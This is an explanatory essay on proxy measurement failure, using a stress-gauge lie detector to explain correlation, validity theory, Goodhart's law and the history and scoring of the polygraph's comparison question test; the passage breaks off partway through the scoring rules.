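# Proxy measurement failure: when a test detects a correlate of the property it is meant to detect

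## What it means to measure a correlate of a property

Many tests detect a correlate of a property, something that usually accompanies it, rather than the property itself. For example, a test may detect stress rather than lying, or a witness's confidence rather than accuracy. Such a test works as long as the correlate and the property occur together. When they don't, the results look much the same, and people who still take them as evidence of the property reach wrong conclusions. This is proxy measurement failure. Psychologists, doctors, economists and computer scientists have all encountered it, often under other names.

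Suppose an interviewer tries to catch liars with a gauge that detects stress perfectly. The interviewer questions 200 people, of whom 100 lie. Eighty of the liars are stressed, and so are 20 of the truth-tellers. If the interviewer judges every stressed person to be lying and everyone else to be truthful, the verdict is right for 80 liars and 80 truth-tellers, or 160 of the 200 people. Then a harsher interviewer takes over. Eighty of the liars are still stressed, but now so are 60 of the truth-tellers. The gauge still detects stress perfectly, but the verdict on lying is right for only 120 of the 200 people.

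The interviewer wants to detect lying, so lying is the *target property*. Stress is a *correlate* of lying, which means it tends to occur with lying but can occur without it. Stress becomes a *proxy* once someone measures it in place of lying. The *reading* is whether the lamp is on or off. Counting the correct verdicts requires knowing independently who lied, and that knowledge is the *ground truth*. The example stipulates who lied, which real interviewers cannot do.

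The gauge also has perfect *reliability*, meaning that repeating the test gives the same reading, whatever the test measures. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by an arm of the US National Academies, distinguishes several kinds of reliability: the same procedure may give the same result twice on one person, different examiners may reach the same conclusion, and the answers within one test may agree with each other. A test can be reliable in all these ways and still not measure what its users want it to measure. Whether it does is a question of *validity*, and specialists disagree about what validity requires.

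| | First interview | Harsher interview |
|---|---|---|
| Stressed liars, of 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Stressed truth-tellers, of 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Correct verdicts on stress, of 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Correct verdicts on lying, of 200 | 160 | 120 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 60% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The *hit rate* is the share of liars that the test flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of truth-tellers that it flags. The harsher interview makes the test worse only by raising the false positive rate. The *AUC* (area under the curve) combines the two kinds of error in one number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen liar has a higher reading than a randomly chosen truth-teller, counting a tie as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. In the first interview, the liar is stressed and the truth-teller calm with probability 0.8 × 0.8 =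 0.64, and the two tie with probability 0.32, so the AUC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. In the harsher interview, the same calculation gives 0.32 + 0.28 = 0.60.

The AUC is most useful when a test gives a graded reading and the user has to choose a cutoff. For a test with an AUC of 0.8, the National Research Council shows that a lenient cutoff catches 50 percent of deceivers and wrongly flags 12 percent of truthful people, while a strict one catches 88 percent and wrongly flags 50 percent. Moving the cutoff trades one kind of error for the other, but it leaves the AUC unchanged and can't restore the separation between liars' and truth-tellers' readings that was lost in the harsher interview.

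The share of correct verdicts generally also depends on the *base rate*, which is how common the target property is among the people tested. The hit rate and false positive rate do not depend on it. The base rate in the example is one half. If only 20 of the 200 people in the harsher interview were lying, the gauge would give correct verdicts for 88 of the 200.

Without knowing who lied, the harsher interviewer can't tell whether the lamp lit more often because people were tenser or because more of them lied. The lamp lit for 100 people in the first interview and 140 in the second. An interviewer who trusts the error rates from the first interview will calculate from the 140 lights that about 167 of the 200 people lied, when the true number is still 100.

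A change of interviewer could realistically affect a polygraph result. Polygraph examiners told the National Research Council's committee that they could influence the strength of an examinee's bodily reactions, and practitioners typically give little weight to a chart recorded under conditions friendly to the examinee. The committee also points out that if a test comes out positive for a truthful person who fears a false accusation, it is responding to fear as well as deception.

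### Truth, sincerity and composure

People discussing "lie detection" tend to conflate three questions: whether a statement is true, whether the speaker believes it, and whether the speaker is calm.

A statement can be a lie without being false. The traditional definition, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), is that to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, with the intention that this person believe it to be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the man is elsewhere, but the comrade happens to be there, and the guards arrest him. The prisoner has lied under the traditional definition, although what he said was true.

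The reverse case matters more in practice. A witness who sincerely picks the wrong man out of a line-up would pass a perfect lie detector, because the witness is not lying. If 10 of the 100 truth-tellers in the stress-gauge example were honestly mistaken, even a flawless lie detector would pass all 10 of their false statements. A court needs another kind of evidence to establish who committed the crime.

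A detector of lies also misses some attempts to deceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Mary, whose boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino that week. She replies that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went out with him the night before. On the traditional definition of lying, Mary misleads her boyfriend without lying, because she believes what she says.

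Composure is a further step away from the truth. A stress gauge responds to fear, which an honest person may feel and a practised liar may not. Even an examinee's own sense of having told the truth can vary while the facts stay the same. The National Research Council describes security screening in which an examiner may ask employees whether they have ever given classified information to an unauthorised person. One employee might react on remembering a classified report that he or she failed to wrap properly for a one-minute trip outside a secured area. Another employee with the same lapse might not think it relevant, and so might not react. Both could answer "no" and produce different readings.

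Someone who uses a stress gauge to find out what happened assumes that a calm speaker is sincere and that a sincere speaker is correct. Either assumption can be wrong even when the other is right.

### Why a property and its correlate go together

How long a proxy lasts depends on why it worked. Two things correlate statistically when they occur together more often than they would if they were unrelated. Of the 200 people in the first interview, 50% are liars and 50% are stressed, so if lying and stress were unrelated, 25% would be stressed liars. The actual figure is 40%. In the harsher interview, 70% are stressed, so 35% would be stressed liars if the two were unrelated, and the actual figure is still 40%. The gap has shrunk from 15 percentage points to 5, so most of the correlation has gone even though the liars behave as they did before.

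The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that whenever two events correlate, either one causes the other or a third event causes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) reviews the idea and several disputed counterexamples. The best case for a test designer is when the target property causes the correlate, as when lying causes stress. (Causation can also run the other way, as when a flustered person blurts out a lie.) Even then, the test is reliable only to the extent that nothing else causes the correlate. If a harsh interviewer also causes stress, a high stress reading is much weaker evidence of lying.

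A correlate and a property can also be linked because they share a cause. A drop in air pressure makes the mercury in a barometer fall and often brings a storm, but the barometer has no effect on the weather. If the barometer is faulty and the mercury stays put while the pressure drops, a storm is just as likely as if the barometer were working.

In Reichenbach's example of a travelling theatre troupe, the leading man and leading lady usually eat together, and the restaurant serves them tainted food on 10 percent of occasions. Each falls ill with probability 0.8 after tainted food and 0.1 otherwise. Overall, each is ill 17 percent of the time, and both are ill together 7.3 percent of the time, compared with 2.9 percent if their illnesses were independent. When the leading lady is ill, the chance that the leading man is also ill is therefore 0.073 / 0.17, or about 43 percent, so her health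 is quite an informative proxy for his. If the troupe switches to a restaurant that never serves tainted food, his chance of illness falls to 10 percent whether or not she is ill. Her health then provides no information about his, although neither actor's constitution has changed.

Lying and stress could be correlated because they share a cause. Fear of prison might make a guilty suspect both lie and sweat, with no direct link between the two. A stress gauge would then be tracking fear, and it would not help identify the liars among suspects who were all equally afraid.

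In the remaining pattern, the link exists only in the sample studied. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* gives the example of an ear, nose and throat clinic. Suppose ear infections and throat infections occur independently in the general population. They will not be independent among the clinic's patients, because a patient without an ear infection has probably come about something else, such as a throat infection. To take invented figures, suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, 100 have ear infections and 100 have throat infections, including 10 who have both, and that everyone with either infection goes to the clinic and nobody else does. Of the clinic's 190 patients, 90 have healthy ears, and all 90 have throat infections, so healthy ears perfectly predict a throat infection among patients. In the town as a whole, 10 percent of people have a throat infection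 whether or not their ears are healthy.

Epidemiologists call this collider bias, and it became a practical concern during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many studies drew on people who were in hospital or had taken a test. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* describes such associations as properties of the sample rather than of the individuals in it, so they don't carry over to people outside it. Misleading associations can also arise without selection. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen over the past few centuries, an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher Elliott Sober. In a sample of past years, higher bread prices therefore go with higher sea levels, but that is no reason to expect cheaper bread to lower the sea.

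An accuracy figure alone does not show which of these patterns produced it. The gauge's 160 correct verdicts would look the same whether lying caused the stress, fear caused both, or the researcher had recruited nervous people to play the liars. In the first case the gauge might work for years, but in the last it would fail on the next group of people.

### Random error and Goodhart's law

Every instrument makes random errors, and the standard remedy is to repeat the measurement. A noisy detector that responds to lying itself might give the right answer 80 percent of the time, with each error independent of the last. In a single round of 200 people, it would get about 160 right, the same as the stress gauge. Taking the majority of three readings per person would raise its accuracy to about 90 percent, and five readings would raise it to about 94 percent.

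Taking more readings with the stress gauge does not correct its errors, because the 20 stressed truth-tellers light the lamp every time and the 20 calm liars never do. More readings give a better estimate only of stress, which the gauge already measured perfectly. They may even do harm, since an interviewer who has seen the lamp come on five times is likely to feel surer of a wrong verdict. A second session on another day would clear truth-tellers who were tense only because they had slept badly, but not those who are afraid of a false accusation every time. Agreement among experts has the same limit, since two scorers can agree perfectly about a chart that records fear. According to the National Research Council, discussions of agreement between examiners in polygraph research have dealt almost entirely with whether different people or computer programs score the same chart alike.

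Proxy measurement failure is easily confused with Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once they are used for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reworded the remark in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern popularised it a year later. Its familiar form is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

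The usual examples involve people responding to a reward. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) retell the story of French officials in Hanoi who in 1902 paid a bounty for rat tails to reduce the number of rats. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but tailless rats were soon running about the city, perhaps left alive to breed, and some people had begun to farm rats. The paper calls this "proxy failure", which sounds like proxy measurement failure but covers less. In its account, pressure towards proxy failure arises when rewards or selection depend on the proxy and there are ways to raise the proxy that do not serve the goal.

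Something similar can happen in lie detection. Suppose that liars in the first interview learn about the gauge, and half of the 80 stressed ones take a sedative. The lamp now lights for 40 liars and 20 truth-tellers, so the interviewer is right about 40 liars and 80 truth-tellers. That is 120 out of 200, the same score as in the harsher interview, and the AUC is again 0.60. But here the hit rate fell because liars who stood to gain from a calm reading deliberately produced one. In the harsher interview, nobody was trying to manipulate the reading, and the truth-tellers could not stay calm even though they had every reason to.

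Goodhart's law can apply even when nobody cheats, so the border is less sharp than the sedatives example suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, two of which require only selection on an imperfect measure. If an employer hires the calmest of 200 applicants in the hope of getting the most honest, the choice favours honesty but also everything else that keeps people calm, so the person hired will probably be less exceptional in honesty than in calmness. Selection can also reach a range where the old relationship between the measure and the property no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of pushing a measure higher depends on how the gap between the measure and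 the goal is distributed. When very large gaps are common enough, pushing the measure ever higher can damage the goal and not merely stop helping it.

The harsher interview involves no such push, since nobody rewards calm or picks out extreme readings. The correlation depended on circumstances that then changed. John and colleagues expect even random change in a complex environment to weaken the link between a proxy and its goal, because someone found the proxy to work in a limited set of conditions and there are far more in which it might not. A new interviewer with a sharper manner can be enough to make the proxy fail, though optimisation speeds up the process by steering towards the conditions in which it fails.

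## When a correlation makes a test valid and when it does not

A defender of the polygraph might reply that all measurement is indirect, so sweating can indicate lying just as the expansion of mercury indicates temperature. A nurse infers a fever from the length of the mercury column in a thermometer, and a polygraph examiner infers a lie from recorded bodily reactions such as sweating and changes in breathing.

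The thermometer is indirect too, so the difference must lie in how each instrument's reading is connected to the property. A barometer's readings correlate with both air pressure and storms, but most people would say that it measures air pressure and only predicts storms.

In 1927 the psychologist Truman Kelley wrote that a test is valid if it measures what it purports to measure. Most specialists accept this as a slogan but disagree about what "measures" means.

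### Correlation with a criterion

The oldest answer is that a test measures whatever it correlates with. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes the usual procedure. An investigator gives people the test, independently measures what the test is meant to reveal about them (the criterion), and calculates the correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, 0 means no straight-line relationship, and −1 means a perfect inverse one.

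This approach is attractive because anyone can check the result without a theory of how the test works. An employer who finds that a block-sorting test picks out good workers does not need to know why. Calculated the same way, the correlation between the stress gauge's lamp and lying is 0.60 in the first interview and 0.22 in the harsher one.

Defining validity as correlation counts far too many tests as valid. The psychologist J. P. Guilford accepted in 1946 that a test would be valid for anything with which it correlates. Borsboom (2017), in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, points out that in the social sciences nearly everything correlates at least slightly with everything else, so every test would be valid to some degree for nearly everything. Requiring a high correlation does not solve the problem. Height and weight correlate at about 0.80 in the general population,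 but a scale does not measure height. Similarly, recording thunder does not measure lightning, even though the loudness of thunder may correlate perfectly with the intensity of lightning because both depend on the strength and distance of the same electrical discharge.

A correlation also depends on who or what the investigator tests. Borsboom imagines using an error-free metre stick on rods that all have the same length. The stick measures every rod correctly, but its readings cannot correlate with length because length does not vary. The stress gauge's correlation with lying also fell when only the interviewer changed.

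Validating a test against a criterion raises the question of what validates the criterion. Hathcoat (2013), in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*, illustrates the problem with the philosopher Roderick Chisholm's example of sorting good apples from bad ones by colour. To find out whether colour works, the sorter must already have another way of recognising good apples, and that method needs checking too. This regress matters little when the criterion is what the test's user cares about, such as job performance, but much more for an attribute like anxiety, which nobody can observe directly.

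### Why two good correlations may not make a third

An instrument's reading doesn't necessarily correlate with a property just because both correlate with some third thing, though people often argue for proxies this way. For example, a sweat sensor may help to identify liars, but that doesn't follow from the fact that liars tend to be stressed and stressed people tend to sweat.

Suppose that the property and the correlate have a correlation of *a*, and the correlate and the reading have a correlation of *b*. The correlation between the property and the reading can then lie anywhere between

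*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) and *ab* + √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

We can see why by picturing each variable as an arrow, with the correlation between two variables equal to the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A correlation of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45.6 degrees. If the arrows for lying and for the reading are on opposite sides of the arrow for stress, they are about 91 degrees apart, and their correlation is −0.02. If they are on the same side, they can coincide, which gives a correlation of 1.

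| Correlation at each of the two links | Product of the two | Lowest possible correlation of property and reading | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

Two positive correlations, *a* and *b*, guarantee a positive third only if *a*² + *b*² is greater than 1. Many correlations in psychology are too weak to meet this condition.

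Suppose a person's stress is the sum of two unrelated and equally variable parts, one due to lying and one due to fear of the examiner. Stress then correlates at about 0.71 with each part. An instrument that responds only to the fear will correlate at about 0.71 with stress and at zero with lying. One research team could correctly show that liars are more stressed, and another that the instrument detects stress, even though the instrument can't detect lies.

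The perfect stress gauge avoids this problem because *b* is 1, so its correlation with lying equals *a*. For real instruments, *b* is less than 1. Cronbach and Meehl raised a similar concern about a proposal that psychologists could apply what they knew about an established test's predictive power to a new test that predicts scores on it. They replied that this is accurate only if the two tests correlate so highly that neither has appreciable reliable variation of its own.

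The correlation between the reading and the property equals the product of their correlations with the correlate, *ab*, if all the relationships are linear and the property is related to the reading only through the correlate. When both correlations are 0.7, the product is 0.49. To know whether these conditions hold, a researcher needs some understanding of what produces the readings, which the two correlations don't provide.

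### A network of laws

To bring this kind of understanding into testing, Cronbach and Meehl proposed *construct validity* for cases in which no available criterion is good enough. They defined a construct as an attribute, such as anxiety proneness, that researchers postulate and assume to show itself in test performance. Researchers define the attribute by stating the laws that connect it to other attributes and to things they can observe. Cronbach and Meehl called these laws a "nomological network". To gather evidence that a test measures the attribute, researchers check whether its scores behave as the network predicts.

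"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the example of a test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure anxiety proneness, but it might also measure academic ambition. Further studies find that it correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, at 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt thinking, and at 0.68 with an established anxiety questionnaire. Its correlations with social class and vocational aims are negligible, which counts against ambition. These negligible correlations are as important to the interpretation as the strong ones. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske later developed this idea under the name "discriminant validity".

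The best argument for this approach is that it explains how the thermometer came to be trustworthy. People at first had only touch to judge heat by, and noticed that mercury expanded in things that felt hot. If they had treated touch as the final criterion, the thermometer could never have been better than touch. But different observers agreed on the mercury's height, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and the pressure of a gas rose almost linearly with the reading. Physicists already trusted the thermometer over touch by the time the kinetic theory of heat explained why the mercury expanded.

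To justify trust in the polygraph in the same way, its defenders would need a theory of lying that predicts the readings in easy cases and also in hard ones, such as when a liar is relaxed or a truthful person is terrified.

Borsboom objects that psychology has few networks detailed enough to pick out one attribute. If intelligence is defined as whatever goes with more general knowledge and less criminal behaviour, many other attributes fit the definition. Likewise, "whatever makes people sweat when they answer an accusation" fits lying, fear, anger and embarrassment. Hathcoat reports a relative consensus that researchers in education and the social sciences have not found networks of the kind Cronbach and Meehl described.

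In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack (2021) puts more of the blame on psychologists, few of whom have followed the original advice. Schimmack wants them to measure each attribute by several independent methods, model the causes of the correlations, and report how much of the variation in scores comes from the attribute. The limited evidence suggests that this share is about 30 to 50 percent for rating scales.

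Such estimates are hard to make precise, as an example from Cronbach and Meehl shows. Suppose a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which by definition has nothing to do with creativity. Then at least 16 percent (0.40 squared) of the test's reliable variation is irrelevant. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, a tentative minimum for the relevant share is 36 percent (0.60 squared). The relevant share then seems to lie between 36 and 84 percent. The minimum is tentative because the test and the task might overlap in something other than creativity, which is the problem of chained correlations again.

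### Validity as a property of interpretations

The same barometer reading can support the claim that air pressure is falling and the claim that a storm is coming, but the two claims need different evidence. It may therefore be a mistake to ask whether the barometer itself is valid.

Cronbach and Meehl had already written that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Messick made this idea central to validity theory in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*. He treated validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretation of scores and the actions people base on them. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, also applies validation to interpretations and uses. In Kane's approach, as Hathcoat explains it, the tester states the inferences that lead from the scores to a conclusion and then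 looks for evidence for each one. A teacher who uses twenty statistics questions to judge achievement in one course may need only modest evidence, while a more ambitious conclusion from the same questions may need much stronger evidence.

A polygraph chart may well be evidence that one question disturbed a person more than another without being evidence that the person lied.

Messick also uses the term *construct-irrelevant variance* for differences in scores caused by something other than the property the test is meant to measure. If a history exam uses difficult prose, poor readers will get low marks even when they know the history. The effect of reading ability is a fault if the marks are meant to measure historical knowledge, but it may improve a forecast of how people will do in a job that requires both history and reading.

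Borsboom thinks that Messick has confused a fact about a test with the evidence for that fact. *Validity* is whether the test measures the attribute, and *validation* is the work of finding out. Thermometers responded to temperature before anyone had worked out the kinetic theory, and the theory only gave people better reasons to believe that they did. Messick, by contrast, accepts that a test's validity changes with the evidence, and describes validity as an evolving property.

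Borsboom also offers a joke test with a single instruction: write down a number between 70 and 130. The test is worthless as a measure, but the interpretation "these scores measure no psychological attribute" is very well supported, so that interpretation has a high degree of validity on Messick's definition. One could count only interpretations of the form "this test measures that attribute", but Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh argue in *Validity and Truth* that calling such an interpretation valid would then add nothing to calling it true.

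Others object that the concept of validity is too broad. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that supporting what a score means and supporting its use are incompatible concerns that should not both be called "validity". Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking psychological measurement*, also reserve the word for measurement.

Some of this dispute is about what the word "validity" should mean. Messick and Kane are right that a tester should state a claim before defending it, and Borsboom's criticism is compatible with that. But their approach leaves open what would make the claim "this instrument measures lying" true.

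### The attribute as a cause of the reading

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the readings.

This causal criterion handles the cases that correlation could not. Heat makes mercury expand, so the thermometer measures temperature. Air pressure pushes up the mercury in a barometer, so the barometer measures pressure. A coming storm only shares a cause with the reading, so the barometer does not measure storms, however well it predicts them. The metre stick measures length because it would have given different readings if the rods had differed in length.

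The polygraph is a harder case. Lying exists, and if it makes some people even slightly more stressed, and stress changes the readings, then variation in lying causes variation in the readings. By this reasoning, the polygraph seems to be a valid measure of lying, but also of fear, lost sleep and the examiner's manner, since these can change the readings too.

*Valid for What?* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) shows what follows if a test counts as a valid measure of anything that affects its results. Suppose intelligence has a small effect on income, and income affects how often people travel for pleasure. A survey of holiday travel would then be a valid measure of intelligence. School test scores would also be valid measures of what pupils had for lunch and of air pollution on the day, since studies have found that both affect the scores.

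Borsboom accepts conclusions of this kind. For him, the height of grass is a valid measure of the genetic quality of the seed, and if a gardener has just mown half the lawn, it is also a valid measure of where the mower has been. He treats whether a test measures an attribute as a yes-or-no question, separate from how well it does so. The position is consistent, but it makes "valid" a very weak claim. If lying causes any of the liars' stress, the stress gauge is valid in the harsher interview, even though it misclassifies 80 of the 200 people there. Larroulet Philippi objects that people use the word to certify tests for use, so a definition under which this gauge is valid invites confusion.

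Larroulet Philippi rejects the obvious fix as too strict. It would require that *all* variations in the attribute, and *only* those, cause variations in the reading. A medical test that misses a single case of a disease would fail, and so would any exam on which a pupil's mood affects the mark.

*Validity and Truth* describes a condition between these extremes, drawn from a family of statistical models. Among people with the same level of the attribute, readings may vary at random but not systematically with anything else. The stress gauge fails this condition because, among people who are all telling the truth, the lamp lights for those who fear a false accusation and stays off for the others.

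So the causal account must also require either that other causes of the test result do not vary among the people tested or that the procedure blocks their effects. Borsboom recommends both as ways of isolating one attribute. The history of the thermometer provides an example of blocking. In the early seventeenth century, experimenters used thermoscopes, tubes whose liquid was open to the air. The liquid moved when either the temperature or the air pressure changed, so the device did not measure either dependably. Sealing the tube prevented air pressure from affecting the liquid.

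Nobody can shield a polygraph from the fear of a false accusation, because that fear arises in the same person as the fear of discovery and reaches the sensors through the same sweat glands. Only the choice of questions and the conditions of the interview could separate the two.

How thoroughly a test must exclude other causes depends on its purpose. Larroulet Philippi gives the example of the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale, which has 17 questions, some about sleep. Depression often causes insomnia, so these answers are informative, and under suitable conditions the scale can show that depression is more common in one region than in another. But a pill that helps people sleep without treating their depression would also improve their scores, so a researcher who tested it with the scale might conclude that it was an antidepressant.

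Tests also can't always be ranked from less valid to more valid. Suppose two more lie detectors are each tried on 100 liars and 100 truth-tellers. The first flags all the liars and 40 truth-tellers, and the second flags 60 liars and no truth-tellers. Both give 160 correct verdicts, but the first is better for clearing people, because everyone it passes is truthful, and the second is better for accusing them, because everyone it flags is lying. Larroulet Philippi uses a similar pair of depression tests to argue that even the degree of a test's validity can depend on what it is used for.

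### Would the reading have been different?

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick asked a closely related question about knowledge: what turns a true belief into knowledge? He answered that the belief must *track* the fact. This means that the person would not hold the belief if it were false, and would still hold it if circumstances were slightly different but it remained true.

The same conditions apply to instruments. A thermometer that shows a fever would have shown a lower reading if the patient's temperature had been normal. It would still have shown the fever if the patient had been more worried or the nurse less friendly.

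If a liar's only source of stress was the lie, the stress gauge's lamp would have stayed off had the person told the truth, but if the interviewer was frightening enough to cause stress anyway, the lamp would still have come on. Suppose that the liars would have reacted like the truth-tellers if they had told the truth, and that lying never calms anyone down. In the first interview, 20 of the 80 stressed liars would have been stressed even without lying, so the lamp meets Nozick's first condition for the other 60. In the harsher interview, 60 of the 80 would have been stressed anyway, so the lamp meets the condition for only 20. The hit rate is 80 percent in both interviews, but most of the hits in the harsher one would have occurred without the lie.

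The barometer is a less clear case because the answer depends on how we imagine the storm's absence. The mercury would have stayed up if the pressure had never dropped, but it would have fallen just as low if the pressure had dropped and the storm had turned aside. The second scenario is the informative one because it removes the storm but keeps the correlated drop in pressure.

Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, also from 1981, replaces this "what if" with a probability. A signal carries the information that something is true only if, given the signal and the background conditions, the probability that it is true is 1. When the lamp is on, the probability that the person is stressed is 1, but the probability that the person is lying is 0.80 in the first interview and 0.57 in the harsher one. For Dretske, the lamp therefore carries the information that the person is stressed,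 but not that the person is lying.

Dretske required a probability of 1 so that information could pass along a chain without loss. If 0.9 were enough, a reading could make it 90 percent probable that a person is stressed, and stress could make it 90 percent probable that the person is lying, while the reading made lying only 81 percent probable or less, which is below the threshold.

No real instrument is perfect, and Dretske answered this objection by treating some conditions as fixed. A voltmeter's reading depends on the resistance of its leads as well as on the voltage, but if that resistance has no real chance of varying, the reading carries information about the voltage alone. Likewise, a thermometer's reading carries information about temperature alone as long as its tube stays sealed. A truthful person's fear can't count as a fixed condition, because it varies from one interview to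 the next.

Neither philosopher offers a mechanical test of validity, because someone still has to judge which possibilities are realistic enough to matter, but both show which cases to examine. A researcher testing whether an instrument detects lying should look at truthful people who are as frightened as a liar would be. If their readings resemble liars' readings, the instrument is detecting fear.

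### When prediction is enough

If prediction is the only aim and conditions are stable, a correlate may be enough. A sailor deciding whether to leave harbour wants to know whether a storm is likely, and a falling barometer is good evidence of one even though it doesn't measure storms.

Psychologists have built successful tests on correlations. According to Cronbach and Meehl, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire, originally rested on the observation that psychiatric patients and other people answered its items differently. Psychologists who build such a test don't need to explain why a particular answer goes with a particular diagnosis.

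A good predictor may have to be a poor measure. Borsboom notes that items measuring the same attribute should correlate with one another, whereas a forecaster wants items that each add something new. In a made-up example, two instruments each correlate at 0.5 with the arrival of storms. If both are barometers and correlate at 0.9 with each other, the best combination of their readings correlates at only 0.51 with storms. If one is a barometer and the other a wind gauge, and their readings are unrelated, the best combination correlates at 0.71. The second pair predicts storms better, but its combined score does not measure any single property, such as pressure or wind.

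A purely predictive test gives little indication of where it will stop working. Cronbach and Meehl observe that counsellors often have to predict behaviour in unusual situations for which nobody has calculated the test's correlation. They then need some idea of what the test measures. A polygraph examiner who moves from questioning theft suspects to screening job applicants has the same problem. The old correlation might carry over, but the examiner would have reason to expect this only if they knew what produces the readings or had checked the test against ground truth in the new setting.

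Even where a correlate is enough, the user has to notice if conditions change. Someone who forecasts storms with a barometer learns within a day or two whether each forecast was right, so they will soon notice a run of bad ones. But a polygraph examiner who passes a liar may never find out that the result was wrong.

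## What the polygraph responds to

A polygraph records several bodily functions at once while a person answers questions. Rubber tubes around the chest and abdomen expand with each breath. Electrodes on the fingers or palm pass a small current through the skin, which conducts better when the sweat glands are active. A cuff on the upper arm tracks changes in blood pressure, and some examiners add a fingertip clip that measures the pulse with infrared light. A computer plots the signals as lines on what examiners call a chart.

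*A review of the polygraph* (Synnott, Dietzel and Ioannou, 2015) attributes the instrument to several people. In 1914 the Italian psychologist Vittorio Benussi published findings on how people breathe when they lie, and in 1915 the American psychologist William Marston devised a lie test based on blood pressure. John Larson, a policeman and physiologist in Berkeley, California, built a device in 1921 that recorded blood pressure, heart rate and breathing together. His protégé Leonarde Keeler made it portable and added the skin measurement in 1938. The sensors have changed little since then, though the questions examiners ask have changed.

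Keeler's method compared a relevant question, such as "Did you rob the bank on Friday?", with an irrelevant one, such as "Is today Monday?" Examiners treated a stronger reaction to the first question as a sign of lying. But an innocent suspect also has more reason to react to an accusation of robbery than to a question about the day of the week. The National Research Council notes that even David Raskin and Charles Honts, two leading defenders of polygraph testing, concluded that examiners should not use this method.

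The *comparison question test* is meant to solve this problem by comparing the reaction to an accusation with the reaction to another uncomfortable question. Nelson (2015), in *Scientific Basis for Polygraph Testing*, traces the method to the psychologist Walter Summers, who described it in 1939, and to John Reid, an examiner who popularised it in the following decade. Most polygraph examinations in the United States now use some version of it.

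### From interview to verdict

*Utah Approach to Comparison Question Polygraph Testing* (Handler and Nelson, 2008) describes the University of Utah's version of the comparison question test, using a bank robbery as an example. The examiner first invites the suspect to describe the events without interruption. The examiner then attaches the sensors and tells the suspect that lying inevitably produces a bodily reaction. As a demonstration, the suspect writes down a number between 3 and 6, then denies having picked each number from 1 to 7 while the instrument records. This checks the sensors and gives the suspect a reason to believe in the test. Some examiners have rigged such demonstrations, for instance with marked cards.

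Next, the examiner goes through all the questions with the suspect. Three relevant questions ask about the robbery in slightly different words. Three comparison questions ask about minor wrongdoing, such as "Did you ever take anything that did not belong to you?", and usually cover only an earlier period of the suspect's life, to exclude the robbery. The examiner wants the suspect to answer "no" to these, and assumes that this answer is probably a lie because almost everyone has done such things. If the suspect starts to admit a small theft, the examiner shows dismay or rewords the question to begin "Other than what you told me about". The examiner also implies that lying on a comparison question will lead to a failed test, although strong reactions to these questions actually count in the suspect's favour.

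The reasoning is that a robber lies in answer to both kinds of question but has more to fear from those about the robbery, so reacts more strongly to them. An innocent person tells the truth about the robbery but probably lies about the minor wrongdoing, so reacts more strongly to the comparison questions.

In a variant called the directed-lie test, the examiner tells the suspect to answer "no" to a question such as "Have you ever told a lie?" This avoids the manipulation and makes it easier to ask everyone the same questions.

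The examiner reads the whole list aloud at least three times and records a chart each time. Neutral questions, such as whether the lights are on, give the suspect's body time to settle. The examiner changes the order between charts so that each robbery question follows each comparison question once.

The examiner scores the charts by comparing each reaction to a robbery question with the reaction to the comparison question just before it. *The Utah Numerical Scoring System* (1999) gives every channel a score from −3 to +3, negative if the robbery question produced the larger reaction and positive if the comparison question did. For skin conductance, a score of 1 in either direction requires one reaction to be at least twice as large as the other, a 2 at least three times and a 3 at least four times. For blood pressure, the thresholds are 1.5, 2 and 3 times. Examiners usually give breathing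 and finger pulse a zero.

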